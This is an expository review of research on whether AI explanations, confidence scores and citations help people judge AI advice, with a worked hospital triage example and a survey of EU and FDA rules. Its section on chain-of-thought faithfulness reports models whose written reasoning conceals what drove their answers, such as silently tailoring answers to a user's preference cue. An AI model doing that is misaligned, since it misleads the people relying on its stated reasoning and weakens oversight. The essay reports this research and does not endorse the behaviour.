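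That advice goes further than the evidence. The analysis compared results with explanations to results without them across experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. It put all explanations in one category, so a path through a maze would count the same as a list of feature weights. The results varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, but they had too few experiments to test this. Their finding is good evidence against a large benefit from explanations in general, but weak evidence about any particular kind. Mishra and colleagues cite another meta-analysis with a similar conclusion, which found that AI assistance improved performance but explanations added no benefit over predictions alone.

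The result did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer and when to trust the AI's.

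## When a language model writes the explanation

The emergency doctor's aid could explain its diagnosis with a paragraph instead of a box. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write that a patch in the left lung blurs the outline of the heart and that the patient's fever fits an infection. If the aid's diagnosis had been bronchitis, the same model could have written an equally smooth paragraph supporting it. So the quality of the writing is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

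Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer may not have come from that reasoning, though a reader would naturally assume it did.

### Whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when everything in the question that affects the answer does so through the written steps. If the model can also go straight from the question to the answer, the reasoning is unfaithful, and the steps may look sound and agree with the answer without having produced it. For example, an aid could base its answer on the "portable" mark on a bedside X-ray and then write an explanation that discusses only the lung.

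Even when some steps do matter, it can be hard to tell which. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step changed a model's chance of reaching the answer it finally gave. They define a step's importance as

*A* = *Q* − *V*

where *V* is the probability of reaching that answer if the model continues from the text before the step, and *Q* is the probability if it continues from the text that includes the step. To estimate these, they cut the reasoning off at each point and had the model finish it 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error in its set-up. The first of these remarks changed nothing. The second led to the discovery of a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, so *A* was 0.42.

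The two remarks looked equally important on the page. Du and colleagues tested whether other language models could pick out the steps that mattered. Capable models did better than a simple baseline, but far worse than they could have if the text had fully revealed each step's importance. The experiment did not test human readers, who might do better or worse.

A step with an *A* of zero may still have been useful, because the model might otherwise have written a different sentence that served the same purpose. For a similar reason, Du and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a small model with its reasoning mode on had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write. The model was more likely than not to succeed from the first step onwards in 61% of its responses with the mode on, compared with 24% with it off. But each of the 50 continuations contained fresh reasoning,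 so a high probability of success at the start shows only that the model usually reasoned its way to the right answer.

Reasoning text can also leave out something that influenced the answer. Suppose the doctor's aid can search her notes, which show that she tends to diagnose bronchitis, and this makes it more likely to answer bronchitis. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in similar situations. They gave each model a question with two sides, such as how a county should vote on resettling refugees, and a clue about which side the user preferred. They recorded whether the answer took that side and whether the reasoning stated an intention to tailor it. If a share *f* of answers follow the clue, and a share *v* of those come with such a statement, the share of all answers that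 follow the clue without such a statement is *f*(1 − *v*). For example, if *f* is 50% and *v* is 40%, this share is 30%.

All 15 models stated the intention less often when the clue came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's own message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. The models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary gave it directly. Some answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, leaving no tailoring to mention. Still, a doctor who read the reasoning to see what had influenced the advice could easily miss the effect of her own notes.

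### Finding mistakes in written reasoning

Unfaithful reasoning can still help a reader check an answer if she can spot the mistakes in the reasoning. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, studied how the format of the reasoning affects readers' ability to do this. They recruited 50 people through university classes to compare six formats of reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-5. The 27 problems covered arithmetic, logic and factual questions, and GPT-5 had answered each correctly in all six formats. For nine of the problems, the researchers planted a single mistake in some of the texts, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, producing 42 flawed texts. Each participant looked for mistakes in the reasoning for one problem, shown in all six formats, and rated the formats for trust on another problem.

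| Format | Overall favourite | Found the planted mistake | False alarms on sound reasoning | Would rely on it (1 to 5) | Easy to understand (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 | 3.62 |
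| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| Reusable template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 | 3.08 |

Lim and colleagues found that plain step-by-step text did best on every measure except popularity. People most liked a plan followed by a solution, but they found the planted mistake in that format only 57.1% of the time. They were much better at finding mistakes in a series of smaller problems, though they also reported mistakes in about a fifth of the versions that had none. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them check an answer.

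These percentages come from at most 50 judgments per format, divided between flawed and sound texts. False-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would result from two and five errors in 26 judgments. The plan was only slightly more popular than the plain text, with 13 votes to 11. The difference in how often participants found mistakes is harder to attribute to chance. But participants saw the same problem six times, so they may have found some mistakes by comparing versions, which a doctor with one explanation can't do.

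Only one format included reliability information. It gave the answer GPT-5 reached most often in several attempts, with the share of attempts that reached it. Nobody chose this format as their favourite, and people said they would rely on it less than on plain steps.

Mistakes are harder to find when the question has no clear answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgment about whether a pictured situation was morally acceptable. The AI's reasoning was either sound or flawed by a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how far they agreed with the judgment, then whether they would trust the system to make similar ones. In the table, d′ measures how well people told flawed reasoning from sound, calculated from the published rates.

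| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | d′ | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People who agreed with the judgment tended to trust the system (a correlation of 0.82), and people who trusted it were less likely to report an error (−0.45). Park and colleagues infer that people judge the system mainly by whether they like its conclusion, and that agreement makes them less critical. That may be true, but the second correlation would also appear if spotting a mistake made people trust the system less, as it should. Consistent with this, average trust fell with every kind of flaw.

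Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice, presumably because the reader has to know what should have been there. They were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined ordinary reasoning by six models. The researchers asked everyone directly about errors, so readers who aren't asked would probably miss even more of them.

A confident tone in the reasoning, with words such as "clearly" and "definitely", also lowered the odds that people would report an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone, but it had no detectable effect on agreement or trust. A trust questionnaire would therefore not have shown this effect.

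### Persuasive explanations

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that persuasive writing did less than they had predicted to make people follow an AI. In their study, 320 people judged whether adults earned more than a certain income or whether students had passed a course. Everyone saw predictions by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that the researchers had told GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and participants couldn't answer until it was complete.

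The explanations led people to follow the predictions more often, but didn't make them more accurate. The researchers had expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness, but only the neutral explanations raised it significantly (p = 0.03). The extreme ones may have put people off. They also slowed people down, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared.

An exploratory analysis suggests why accuracy didn't improve. With explanations, people followed more of the wrong predictions, and in some groups this increase was larger than for correct predictions. So the explanations, like Display B in the earlier example, seem to have made people more willing to agree without helping them judge the advice. This happened even though participants learned the right answer after every decision and could see how often GPT-4o was wrong.

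### Citations as signals and as checks

A citation gives the reader a way to check an answer, but it also makes the answer look well researched. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) separated these effects by giving some participants irrelevant citations. Each of the 303 participants asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, which were relevant web pages for some participants and pages from earlier participants' questions for others.

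Citations raised trust even when they were random, although relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised it no more than one did. People saw only a number in brackets and had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), so few people can have been responding to the content of the sources.

People who looked at a citation trusted the answer less. When people looked at a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citation (7.73). Seeing an irrelevant address may have cancelled the trust gained from having a citation. But people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to look, which is how Ding and colleagues explain the lower trust. The study didn't score the answers for correctness, so we can't tell from it whether checking helped people reject wrong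 ones.

Even the relevant citations were unfaithful, because ChatGPT hadn't used them to write its answer. The researchers' software added them afterward by searching the web for pages that matched the answer. Those pages could still have helped someone check the answer, but this kind of search will tend to find pages that support an answer whether it is right or wrong.

Citations may work better when the evidence is already on the screen. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten statements by a chatbot about visitors to an online shop. Participants, who all did some data analysis at work, saw the statements alone, with the code behind them, or with citations. Each citation opened a panel showing the analysis steps and their results without code, and the panel was already open when participants rated the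 statement. The study had two experiments with 90 people each. All ten statements were correct in the first, and four were wrong in the second. The ratings below run from −3 to 3.

| | No explanation | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: all statements correct** | | | |
| Accuracy of the statements | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Reliability of the chatbot | 1.10 | 2.40 | 2.60 |
| Own understanding of its steps | 1.00 | 1.47 | 2.40 |
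| **Experiment 2: four statements wrong** | | | |
| Accuracy of correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Accuracy of wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Reliability of the chatbot | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
| Own understanding of its steps | 0.97 | 1.90 | 1.77 |

In the first experiment, code made the chatbot seem almost as reliable as citations did, but it didn't significantly improve people's sense that they understood its steps. Of the 30 people who saw code, 17 were beginners or had never programmed. Many of them probably took the code as a signal that the chatbot had done a proper analysis.

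In the second experiment, participants who saw citations gave the wrong statements very low ratings. However, the display marked each wrong statement in red, along with the figure or step that conflicted with it. Participants didn't have to find the mistakes themselves, so their ratings mostly show that they believed the red marks. These marked citations were closer to a perfectly accurate confidence score than to ordinary citations.

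The results for code are better evidence that people were checking, because nothing in the code display marked the mistakes. People who saw code rated correct statements 2.4 points higher than wrong ones, while people who saw no explanation rated the wrong ones slightly higher.

People in the second experiment also rated the chatbot least reliable with citations, significantly below its rating with code. The low rating was appropriate because the chatbot got four statements in ten wrong. Law and colleagues measured only what people believed, so it is unclear whether those people would have made better decisions.

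### Explaining why the system is unsure

A doctor who sees a confidence score of 60% knows to be careful, but not which findings make the AI uncertain. A language model could add that the patch suggests pneumonia while a normal blood test counts against it. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a way to write such explanations for an AI that judges whether claims are true. The method finds passages where the claim and the evidence, or two pieces of evidence, agree or conflict. It then has the model explain how these passages affect its certainty. People rated these explanations as more helpful than ones written without first finding such passages.

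The paper is part of Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which also includes an experiment on whether such explanations improve decisions. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each, with an AI's verdict and a percentage for its certainty. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another also saw an explanation of the uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could click to read the two documents the AI had used. They then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research. The AI was right on half of the claims.

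| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| d′ | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| c | −0.12 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts, and the d′ values, calculated from the published averages, are almost identical. The small differences in c are in the direction expected if explaining a verdict makes it more persuasive and explaining doubts makes it less persuasive, but they could easily be due to chance.

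The explanations of uncertainty had little chance to help in this experiment, because Warren and colleagues chose the claims so that the AI was right equally often when its certainty was high and when it was low. Even a perfect account of its uncertainty could have helped people identify wrong verdicts only by pointing them to conflicts in the evidence. Participants had no way of knowing that the AI was equally accurate at both levels of certainty, and they used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

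The certainty percentages were also hard to interpret. The AI labeled as false, with 31% certainty, the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as was used to build it. The percentage came from a measure of how evenly the model's output was spread over the possible verdicts. A reader who took it as the chance of being right on a true-or-false question would conclude that the claim was probably true. The explanation of the uncertainty listed a real contradiction in the evidence, but it also listed the similar phrases "expended to" and "invested in building" as a source of uncertainty. Even if that was faithful to the model, it gave the reader no good reason to doubt the verdict. Some participants found these explanations confusing.

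People who had a written explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, perhaps because the explanation seemed to summarise the documents well enough. This didn't noticeably affect their decisions, but the evidence was only a click away and they had up to five minutes for each claim. In an early version of the task, people judged only whether the claims were true. They often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to draw attention back to the AI.

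The evidence could itself work as a signal of reliability. The researchers had removed the sources' names, so some participants looked for other signs of quality, and a few took statistics as a sign that a document was respectable.

### Reasons that quote the evidence

Explanations based on the details of the case look more promising. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems built by different developers. On the questions where a team worked together, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The players were right 43% of the time at first and 82% after seeing the advice. Someone who always knew which of the two AI systems to believe would have scored 78%.

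Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. This is a correlation, so the explanations may not have been the cause. Systems that quoted the right clues may also have given better answers, or the questions may have been easier.

Gor and colleagues also compared which features of explanations were associated with correct AI answers and which were associated with the answers people chose. Correct answers tended to have explanations that another language model rated as coherent and as showing an understanding of the question. People tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. Only grounding in the evidence ranked near the top for both. People therefore noticed this sign of reliability and had some reason to use it, whereas a quotation could simply make an explanation look well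 supported.

Explanations were seldom the main reason teams changed their answers. When teams revised an answer with the AI's help, the researchers attributed 55% of the decisions to agreement between AI systems and 35% to the players' own knowledge. Explanations accounted for 4.4% and confidence scores for 2.2%. Players had good reason to be wary of the scores, because 90% from one system didn't mean the same as 90% from another. When the players and the AI systems disagreed, relying on the scores was little better than guessing.

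In one round, one AI system agreed with the players' answer and reported 95% confidence. The other gave a different answer with 80% confidence, but its explanation cited the text of the question. The players found this explanation more convincing and correctly switched to the second system's answer.

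## Choosing what to show and when

The quiz players chose an answer before they saw the AI systems' advice, whereas the emergency doctor saw everything at once. Designers can choose when to show a user information, and the timing affects how it can help her.

| When it reaches the user | What suits that point | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Accuracy for each kind of case, known weaknesses, practice cases | Set expectations about reliability and teach where the aid fails |
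| With the advice | Confidence score, evidence for the answer | Point out doubtful cases and let the user check them |
| After the user's own first answer | The advice and its evidence | Give her a view of her own to compare with the aid's |
| Only in some cases | An explanation, a pause or a request for a second look | Save effort for the cases that need it |

An explanation can work as a signal of reliability at any of these points. The risk is probably greatest when the explanation arrives with the advice, because a user who hasn't formed her own view has little to compare the advice with.

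### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues tested designs they call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. Medicine already uses some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In their experiment, people had to pick out the ingredient in a meal that was highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

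Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, and one of these added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Three others used cognitive forcing:

- People had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- People gave their own answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- People waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

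Each participant tried two designs, with 12 scored meals in each.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the suggestions (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
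| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow the AI's mistakes, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people with no AI. It did not change overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. That gives a d′ of about 0.2 for the ordinary designs and 0.5 for forcing, while c moves from −0.47 to −0.19. So with forcing, people seem to have become a little better at judging the advice and less willing to take it. If these rates held for other AIs, forcing would lower accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 79% of the time.

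The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Some people in the first design may never have clicked the button, in which case they avoided the AI's mistakes by not seeing them.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. However, complexity was the only rating in the table that differed significantly between the forcing designs and the ordinary ones. The researchers also found that people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation could also mean that people who failed to notice the mistakes saw no reason to dislike the system. Designers should still expect users to complain about a 30-second wait.

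The benefit also depended on the user. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking went from 2% to 11% correct on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. Others went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient.

### Explaining only when trust is low

A designer can also show explanations only when a user seems likely to misjudge the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) describes experiments in which the display depended on how much the user currently trusted the AI. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, gave a final answer, learned the correct one and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

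Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they then accepted its diagnoses. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

In the main experiments, each group had 30 members of the public or 20 doctors. One group never saw explanations, one always saw them, and one saw them only after rating their trust at 4 or below. GPT-4o wrote each explanation, a few sentences supporting the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. When trust was low, showing explanations selectively reduced the rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31% and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%. Always showing them brought no similar benefit and made the doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw explanations met so many misleading ones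 that they stopped believing them.

When trust was high (above 8), the researchers instead showed a short text on why the AI might be wrong, which reduced the acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%. A ten-second pause after the advice, with no extra information, also helped at high trust. At low trust, a message saying that the AI was thinking did not help.

These results are promising, but they don't establish that people got better at judging advice. Srinivasan and Thomason add the share of correct advice rejected to the share of wrong advice accepted, and count a lower total as an improvement. Suppose a distrustful user accepts 35% of correct advice and 12% of wrong advice, for a total of 65 + 12 = 77. An explanation then makes her readier to agree, and she accepts 56% of correct advice and 26% of wrong advice. The total falls to 44 + 26 = 70, but her d′ is 0.79 both times. Making a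 very suspicious user less suspicious is worthwhile if the aid is good, but persuasion can do that without improving her ability to tell correct advice from wrong.

The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait before people could answer, which may explain part of their effect. And the groups may not be comparable at moments of low trust, because the explanations people had seen earlier could affect whose trust was low.

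Outside an experiment, users would rarely rate their trust after every decision. The researchers tried to estimate trust from each user's history with the AI, but their best method's estimates correlated at only 0.51 with the ratings. A confidence score is easier to obtain, and it concerns the advice rather than the user's trust in it.

### Showing the answer and the explanation in stages

Researchers can find out what each piece of information adds by showing the pieces one at a time. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 students solve visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel of a pattern. The students gave an answer and a confidence rating first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing its explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heatmap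 of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations made little difference even on the 206 puzzles where the student and the AI initially disagreed. When the AI was wrong, students were right on 33 of 98 puzzles both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, the number they got right fell from 70 of 108 to 67. With 27 students, the study could have missed a small benefit, but the rise in confidence is itself a problem because people who feel surer of an answer have less reason to seek a second opinion.

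In a second study, 100 students solved ten such puzzles, either alone or with one of four displays from an AI that answered six correctly. They averaged 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI. Adding a paragraph, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference, though students shown probabilities had the highest average. The researchers afterwards worked out a rule that would have scored 69.5% by taking the AI's answer when one option was clearly the most probable and keeping the student's answer otherwise.

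In the third study, which used LSAT questions, explanations helped a great deal. Each of the four groups had 20 students, and the AI again answered six in ten questions correctly.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
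| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations did better both when it was right and when it was wrong, which persuasion alone can't explain. They seem to have checked the explanations, since a reader can test a written argument against the text of a question. The probabilities were of little use because ChatGPT-5 was often almost certain of its wrong answers. But each student saw only four wrong answers, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of errors, so at least one may be a misprint.

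Cohen and colleagues recommend matching the display to the task. Their results favour written explanations for verbal reasoning and probabilities for visual puzzles, though the difference for visual puzzles was not significant. They also suggest using probabilities to mark advice that needs a closer look, and explanations or other evidence to catch the AI's confident mistakes. They acknowledge that their studies also differed in the AI and the quality of its explanations, so the kind of task may not explain the different results.

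### A triage aid

Suppose a hospital is introducing an aid that sorts arriving patients into "urgent" and "can wait", with a nurse making the final decision. In tests, the aid sorted 90% of patients correctly, but only 80% of those over 75, who were a sixth of the total. The aid relies heavily on temperature, and older people with serious infections often have no fever.

The nurses should learn this in training. From the 80% figure they know to be careful with a group of patients, and from the reason they can tell which of those patients to worry about. A general account of the algorithm would be less useful. The students steering ships had an account like that and still followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice. The nurses should also sort some past patients, including some the aid got wrong, first by themselves and then with the aid, and see both sets of results.

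During a shift, the aid flags the fifth of patients for whom its confidence is lowest. It is right about 70% of these and 95% of the rest. Among 1,000 patients it makes 100 errors, 60 of them in the 200 flagged cases. Since most flagged recommendations are still right, the flag should prompt the nurse to check the recommendation rather than reject it. One way is to hide the recommendation for flagged patients until the nurse has entered her own assessment. If the two disagree, a senior colleague decides. This limits cognitive forcing to one patient in five, and the nurse must be able to skip it for anyone in obvious danger.

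The other 40 errors carry no flag, and nurses may come to assume that any unflagged recommendation is correct. The hospital could also hide the recommendation for a small random sample of unflagged patients. That would keep the nurses in practice and show how often unflagged recommendations are wrong.

The explanation should show things the nurse can check at the bedside. It might list the readings behind "can wait", the time of each one, the guideline's limits and anything missing. If the display shows an oxygen level of 97%, she may notice that the patient was wearing an oxygen mask at the time and measure the level again. A chart showing that oxygen contributed 0.3 to the score wouldn't help her do this. A paragraph saying that the patient appears stable wouldn't either, although it might well make her more confident.

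The hospital should test the display on past patients with known outcomes before using it. The table gives invented results per 1,000 patients for three versions of the display. The last column gives total harm, with one point for each correct recommendation a nurse rejects and ten for each wrong one she accepts.

| Display | Correct advice accepted (of 900) | Wrong advice accepted (of 100) | Right decisions | d′ | Harm |
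|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 810 | 40 | 870 | 1.53 | 490 |
| With a fluent summary | 855 | 55 | 900 | 1.52 | 595 |
| With readings to check | 810 | 25 | 885 | 1.96 | 340 |

The summary, like Display B in the earlier example, raises acceptance and accuracy but not d′, and it does the most harm here. The readings raise d′ and do the least harm.

Measuring d′ takes more data than measuring acceptance, because wrong advice is rare. Its variance is approximately

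H(1 − H) / [*n*ᵣ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [*n*𝓌 φ(z(F))²]

where *n*ᵣ and *n*𝓌 are the numbers of right and wrong recommendations, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. A nurse who judges 40 typical cases sees only four wrong recommendations. With the recommendation alone, the standard error of her d′ would be about 0.7, larger than the difference the hospital hopes to find. Pooling 40 nurses for each display reduces it to about 0.11, or somewhat more if the nurses differ in ability. Using mostly wrong cases would be quicker, but the nurses would learn to distrust the aid.

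The hospital should randomly assign nurses to displays that show the flag, the readings, both, or neither. It should score flagged and unflagged patients separately, because a flag can improve decisions without raising the overall d′. Another group could see a panel that looks just as thorough but contains nothing to check. If those nurses also accept more advice, appearance accounts for part of the effect.

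### Legal requirements

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in areas such as employment, education and essential services. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers, who develop the systems, must give deployers instructions that state the expected level of accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also cover, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

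These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2, 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law.

The accuracy requirement is based on the assumption that reliability information is useful. Figures for particular groups, like the triage aid's 80% for older patients, are more useful than an overall figure, which can't show which advice to reject. But Article 13 only ensures that the hospital receives the figures, and the hospital must then pass them on to the nurse.

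The requirement for interpretable output is based on the assumption that users who understand a system will use it better. The evidence for this is weak, since people who could read every weight in a model still missed its errors. Article 13 doesn't specify a kind of explanation, so a provider could meet its wording either with one that lets users check the answer or with a chart that only looks informative.

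Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. The provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to display a notice. They point out that tiredness, workload and training also affect automation bias, and that the deployer controls many of these factors. They also warn that people could overcorrect and reject good advice.

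In signal detection terms, a warning about automation bias is meant to shift people's threshold. It doesn't show them which advice is wrong, so there is little reason to expect it to raise d′ unless it makes them check. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. In the vehicle-selection task, telling people to check the display carefully didn't improve their use of advice.

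US law puts more weight on the user's ability to check. Software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the Food and Drug Administration explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The fourth is that the software is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The current version of the guidance dates from January 29, 2026 and replaced one issued on January 6, according to a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

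The FDA recommends that developers meet this criterion by giving a plain-language account of how they built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected inputs. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

The criterion depends on verification, the mechanism with the best evidence of the three, and the advice to show missing inputs fits that evidence. The FDA also excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because professionals are unlikely to have time for a review. This agrees with the finding that people check when it is worth the effort. The triage aid would therefore probably fail the fourth criterion however good its explanations were. The emergency doctor's X-ray aid would fail the first, which excludes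 software that analyses medical images. The FDA would regulate both as devices.

The weakness of the fourth criterion is that it depends on what the software is meant to let professionals do. Professionals who can review the basis for a recommendation may not do so. In experiments, many participants spent only seconds on explanations or never opened the sources. The FDA says only that developers may need to test usability in some cases.

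Laux and Ruschemeier see a similar problem in enforcing the European rule. No one can tell from a single bad decision whether automation bias caused it, because that takes a pattern across many decisions. They suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each arrangement for human oversight experimentally, but they expect lawmakers to be reluctant to accept the cost. For the triage aid, such a test would need a few dozen nurses for each display and a set of old cases.
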